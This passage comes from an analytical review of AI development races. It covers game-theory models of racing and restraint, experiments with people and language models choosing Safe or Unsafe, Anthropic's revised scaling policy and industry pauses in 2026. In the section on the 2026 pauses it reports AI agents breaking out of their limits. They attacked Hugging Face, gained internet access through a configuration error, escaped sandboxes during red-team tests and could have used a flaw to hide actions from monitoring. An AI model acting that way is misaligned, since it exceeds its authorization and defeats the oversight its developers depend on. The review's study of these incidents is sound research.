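| 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both keep to the safe pace |
| Above 1 | Both keep to the safe pace, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

(If the rate rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant rate that would make racing equally profitable.)

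In the middle range, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither can make that happen just by slowing down itself. The paper gives an example with a rate of 0.9, in which the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will race regardless, a leader that slows until the rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that races immediately. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader does better by waiting for it.

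Restraint also depends on how far ahead the firms are. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, then pauses until its rival or the safety threshold reaches it. But a leader already far beyond the threshold keeps racing, because a pause would take too long and the leader would face the danger for most of that time while its rival closed the gap. A pact that comes late may therefore have no effect.

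Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms threaten each other, as in the repeated share contest. If either departs from the safe pace, both race forever. When racing is always the best reply to a racing rival, this threat sustains a permanent safe pace if and only if each firm earns at least as much when both keep that pace as when both race.

The threat works less well if a firm can hide its progress. If outsiders see a new model only when the firm deploys it, a rival learns of a breach after a delay. By the paper's formulas, with the profit figures above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, firms can sustain the safe pace if the delay is at most about 0.6 units of time. A firm that raced in secret for that long would gain a lead that raised its profit by 84%. At a disaster rate of 0.7, the longest tolerable delay is 0.2, and the lead would raise profit by 22%. Fudenberg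 and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR work inside the firm.

### When stopping is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a different kind of standoff in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again. That assumption fits a company that disbands its research teams better than one that delays a training run. They also assume that developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

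Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a share contest in which a firm's share depends on its technological lead. A firm that is one step ahead gets 73% of the market, and each further step makes the market for its own product about 35% larger. The danger starts at a rate of 0.2 per step and grows by about half with each step. In the equilibrium they compute, both firms stop together when the rate reaches 0.8. If customers split evenly whatever the firms' technology, the firms stop at 0.3. Competition for customers thus leads them to accept nearly three times as much danger.

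That result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. If noticing takes time, the firm that stops first loses customers while its rival keeps going, and the danger continues. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 1 a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.5, investors discount at 0.2, and the disaster rate is 1 a year, or about a 63% chance within 12 months. Under the paper's definitions, these numbers make racing forever self-enforcing if a firm takes more than two and a half years on average to notice that its rival has stopped.

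Faster detection rules out an endless race, but it also tempts each firm to keep going until it is sure that the other has stopped. While both wait, they carry the technology past the point where they would have stopped under perfect observation. Fudenberg and Koh show that the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay in noticing.

The outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. If it is weak, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse when suspicion is moderate, because each firm can more safely wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the firms may no longer stop simultaneously. With still faster detection, a firm that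 stops first can expect its rival to follow quickly, so stopping becomes worthwhile again.

### One laboratory's restraint

Gan compares a rule that binds every laboratory with a promise made by only one. In his model, a disaster at any of the three laboratories would ruin all of them. If they race, putting half their compute into research on more capable models, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of disaster. The 75% is a scenario taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate from data. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of disaster.

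The table shows what happens when one laboratory cuts its research and the other two respond as suits them best.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Research share its two rivals then choose | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if all three accepted the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The first row is close to a complete halt, and it brings only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would achieve. The rivals slow down somewhat, but each still expects a better chance at the commercial prize by arriving earlier. A laboratory in Gan's race accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, whereas the industry as a whole would accept it for a cut of 0.25 points.

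The size of this gap depends on the assumed level of danger. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of disaster, a racing laboratory accepts a month of delay in exchange for a 1.7-point reduction in risk. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, so it still helps, but the individual laboratory's incentives are much closer to the industry's.

Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. In his model, laboratories choose one research share for the whole race, so they can't notice a breach and respond to it. This rules out the threats that support restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's work and in the repeated share contest. His result is a good guide to a pledge that nobody can check, but it is less useful for a pact between firms that can watch each other. Rivals in his model also can't promise to reward a laboratory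 if it slows first, so Gan has no reason to expect that they would.

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and withhold some results, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Fudenberg and Koh's approach requires only that firms' capability levels be visible, which would reveal much less to a competitor.

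### The calls to pace development

The heads of two leading AI labs said early in 2026 that they would slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis replied "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both answers as evidence that the firms would like to stop together but are afraid to stop first.

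In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace development. In September, Amodei published an essay titled *We must pace the frontier*, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced their support, as Fudenberg and Koh report. These statements fit the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms race or slow down depending on what they expect of each other. But a firm that hoped its rivals would slow down while it carried on would say the same things, so the statements are weak evidence of what any firm will do.

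Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents' profits. The basic share contest partly supports this objection. A deal to hold back raises each firm's profit from 25 to 50 even if the technology poses no danger, and customers get worse models. An outsider who saw only the lower spending couldn't tell whether the firms were holding back for safety or for profit.

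On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race in his model, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

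The accord would do little to encourage restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model either. It doesn't require the companies to publish audit results, so a rival may still not learn about a new model until its release. The auditors will know more than the public does, so a later agreement could set a limit on speed and use them to check it.

Gan notes that such an agreement may raise antitrust concerns because the signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. American officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks there is a case for treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he says his model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless.

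Spending showed no sign of slowing in the months after the accord, as the big technology firms kept to their investment plans. But much of the autumn's spending went on capacity the companies had ordered long before the accord. A developer could also slow its research without spending less, by using more of its chips to serve customers. Rivals would need to see how a developer divided its compute between research and customers to know whether it was keeping a promise to slow down.

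## Do firms take less care over safety when they fall behind?

Testing a model and securing the computers that train it take time, staff and chips that a developer could use for its next release. A developer that has fallen behind therefore has a reason to cut back on both. Outsiders can't see how much a firm spends on safety, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with a simple game and from developers' announcements in 2026.

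### A race between careful and careless firms

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) designed the game in *To regulate or not*. Two firms race to dominate some field of AI, which takes W steps, and the first to finish wins a prize B. The paper calls the steps rounds, but they are stages on the way to a single prize, not model generations. At each step the firms also divide a market V in proportion to their speed. A firm that works safely pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while one that ignores safety pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. With probability q, others find out that a firm's work is unsafe, and it earns nothing from that step. An unsafe firm also runs a risk r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

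The table uses V = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, q = 0.1, r = 0.6 and B = 10,000.

| Firm | Rival | Payoff from one step | Value | Average per step, 100-step race | Average per step, million-step race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | V/2 − c | 1.00 | 51.0 | 1.01 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1−q)·V/(s+1) + q·V − c | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1−q)·sV/(s+1) | 2.16 | 60.9 | 0.87 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1−q²)·V/2 | 1.98 | 30.8 | 0.80 |

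In the 100-step race, two safe firms share the prize and each earn 51 a step, 50 from the prize and 1 from the market. An unsafe firm racing a safe one finishes in 67 steps and takes the whole prize, worth 150 a step. It has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, which lowers its average to 60.9 a step, but that is still more than 51. A safe firm racing an unsafe one gets almost nothing. Each firm therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, and both end up with 30.8 a step.

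In the million-step race, the prize adds at most 0.015 a step, so the firms compete for the market instead. The extra speed from unsafe work no longer makes up for the risk, and safe work is the better choice whatever the rival does. With these numbers, unsafe work is better against any rival in races shorter than about 7,350 steps, and safe work is better against any rival in races longer than 62,500 steps. Between those lengths, each firm does best by matching its rival.

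In short races, two unsafe firms finish s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability r, so both would be better off working safely if r is above 1 − 1/s. But when firms imitate whoever earns more, safe work spreads only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When r is between these thresholds, all the firms would gain if everyone worked safely, yet they drift towards unsafe work. This range widens with more firms in the race, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins.

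Han and colleagues count unsafe work as better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33%. That conclusion depends on averaging earnings per step, so that finishing sooner counts as a gain. It is also based only on the firms' welfare and leaves out customers or bystanders whom a disaster might harm.

The same team's follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models sanctions that safe firms can use to slow an unsafe rival, such as reporting it or refusing to work with it. Imposing a sanction also slows the safe firm. If the sanction is severe enough to stop both firms, safe work wins out everywhere between the two thresholds. Sanctions can hold back useful development when the risk is low, but rewards for safe firms avoid this problem.

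In these models, no firm starts behind, and none bases its choices on who is ahead. Each firm either always takes the same approach or responds to what the other did last.

### People in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the game online. They recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran a company racing against one other company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The payoffs were those in the table above without the chance of discovery, so Unsafe always earned 1.4 units more than Safe.

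A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe then risked losing everything. The risk was the share of rounds they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about as often at 90% (56.4% of the time) as at 60% (55.8%). Players' appetite for risk, measured with a gamble before the race, didn't predict their choices either.

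The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, but the researchers added and recruited this group after seeing the first results. About 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

The claim about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a registered test. The clearest result was that the odds of a person choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had played Unsafe in the previous round.

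The effect of position was weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, and each step behind raised them accordingly. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113).

In other situations the pattern seems to reverse. The paper's coefficients imply that after a round in which both players chose Unsafe, each step ahead raised the odds of another Unsafe choice by about 23%. A simpler analysis, averaged over all situations, also found slightly more Unsafe choices among players who were ahead. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include more people who would have chosen it anyway, and this could hide a real effect of falling behind. But the paper's title is more confident than its results justify.

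The rules also gave followers a financial reason to take risks, because only winners could suffer a setback. A player certain to lose could earn more by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. For a player certain to win a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60%, each Unsafe round earned an extra 1.4 units but added 6.7 percentage points to the risk of losing about 110 units, an expected loss of about 7 units. AI development differs because a careless firm can cause an accident whether it is ahead or behind.

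### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The people in the earlier experiment chose it 56% of the time, and three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs.

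The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, as the theory of falling behind predicts. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often when leading (84%) as when last (87%). Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal has the same cause as in the human data, since a model that often plays Unsafe will often be in the lead.

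The description of the executive affected choices more than the firm's position did. Among the models tested with a full range of descriptions, moving from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. How well the models understood the game is also unclear. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that wasn't one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven may not have made the same mistakes, but this result is a reason for caution. These results are better evidence of how models respond to instructions than of how companies behave.

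### Anthropic's lead condition

In 2026 Anthropic openly made its caution depend on its competitive position. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's earlier promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February and, according to The Edge Singapore, would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

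Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful firm would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

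The change was smaller than it seemed to people who had thought the old promise was binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the new version, points out that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise its main commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. The new policy also keeps some commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that its relevant rivals are doing the same, much like the players in Han's game who work safely for as long as their opponent does. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

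Anthropic was behind OpenAI on Epoch's capabilities index and slightly behind in revenue when it dropped the promise. But it was gaining fast and overtook OpenAI in revenue the next quarter, so it didn't drop the promise because it was losing ground. Its executives may have judged that a pause would do the most harm to the company while it was catching up.

The condition would rarely allow a pause in a close race. Even OpenAI's largest recent lead on Epoch's index lasted only 47 days. A leader that pauses also uses up its lead and then no longer meets the condition. Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, so it has a lot of discretion.

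### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice after its own AI agents broke out of their limits. In July, agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

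During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, reached the live internet and found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used. OpenAI fixed the flaws and moved its training to environments without internet access, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes.

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

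OpenAI also dropped the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Anthropic and Meta also reported pausing or delaying work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

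| Decision | Position at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training, August | Behind Anthropic in revenue | Launched GPT-6 in September; third-quarter revenue rose by nearly half |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August | Ahead in revenue, with relatively weak models that summer | Third-quarter revenue growth slowed from 145% to 45% |
| OpenAI pauses training, 20 September | Behind in revenue, but had just launched GPT-6 | Resumed after 11 days |
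| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Behind in revenue | Released GPT-6.2 in November; annualized revenue was the same in late November as in late September |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Behind on Epoch's index when Muse Spark came out in April | Cost unknown |

The September pause probably set OpenAI's capabilities back only slightly. The record on Epoch's index had been rising by about half a point every 11 days, which is well within the index's margin of error. OpenAI also paused soon after a launch, when a developer has least to lose from a delay.

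Shelving a finished model may have cost more. OpenAI's revenue stalled that autumn while Anthropic's kept growing, but the trouble with GPT-6.2 may explain that, and we don't know how well GPT-6.1 would have sold.

Anthropic's slowdown is just as hard to pin on its pause, given its other troubles that summer.

### Position, incidents or public pressure

In 2026, both leading and trailing firms showed restraint. OpenAI stopped twice and withheld a model while it trailed in revenue, and Anthropic paused while it was ahead. If falling behind made firms careless, most of the restraint should have come from leaders. However, these are only the decisions that companies announced. The theory predicts that lagging firms will quietly shorten their tests, and the table wouldn't show that.

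Incidents explain the timing of the pauses better than competitive position does. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed escapes by its agents. Anthropic announced its pause a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. An incident gives managers a specific fault to repair and a natural point at which to resume. It also gives them a reason to stop that investors and staff will accept, while an abstract risk may not be accepted as one.

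Public pressure was growing over the same months. In July, employees of the leading developers called for tools to pace development. Dario Amodei published his essay on the subject eight days before OpenAI's second pause. This pressure may have made OpenAI more willing to stop and to publish what it found, but it can't explain why the company stopped on 20 September in particular. Earlier in the year, political pressure had pushed the other way. When Anthropic loosened its policy in February, it said that the policy environment had shifted towards competition in AI.

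The firms may also have influenced each other. People in the experiment tended to copy their rival's last choice, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed delays between August and September. Even without an agreement, a firm loses less ground by pausing when its rivals are pausing too. But similar accidents at similar companies would produce the same pattern, and five decisions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

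### When success carries over

Carryover gives a follower a strong reason to gamble. In an earlier example, a firm that went into the last round far behind expected a profit of 4, while a firm that drew level expected 25. The follower would gain from any plan with more than a 16% chance of drawing it level, even if the plan bankrupted it otherwise, since 16% of 25 is 4. Its owners can lose only the 4, and anyone else the plan harms bears the rest of the loss. The leader expected 64, so it had much more to lose.

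Carryover also makes firms that are level lose more by doing safety work. Suppose careful testing delays a release and reduces a firm's market share from 50% to 45%, but lowers the chance of a serious incident by 15 percentage points. The table compares the loss from the delay with the value of the incidents avoided in the two-round contest with carryover.

| Situation | Cost of the delay | Saving if an incident costs a fixed 50 | Saving if an incident wipes out the firm's share |
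|---|---|---|---|
| Market of 100, nothing carries over | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Second market of 100, k = 1 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Second market of 300, k = 1 | 19.3 | 7.5 | 18.8 |

When an incident costs a fixed amount, testing is worthwhile only if nothing carries over from one round to the next. In the bottom row, which describes a decisive round, the delay from testing costs more than twice what the firm would save. A developer would face this situation if it expected its next release to settle who automates AI research first, so the pressure to cut safety work should be greatest when its models are becoming most capable.

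The pressure to take less care is much weaker if an incident would also destroy the firm's position. The benefit of taking care then rises almost as fast as the loss from delay when the firm has more to win, because it would also lose more in an incident. For the same reason, the size of the prize does not affect Han's thresholds for short races, where a disaster also takes away the prize.

OpenAI's experience is closer to the fixed-cost case. Its revenue kept pace with Anthropic's in the quarter when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The GPT-6 launch may have hidden some of the damage, but customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers. If they continue to forgive incidents of that size, developers will have little commercial reason to slow down for safety in a decisive round.
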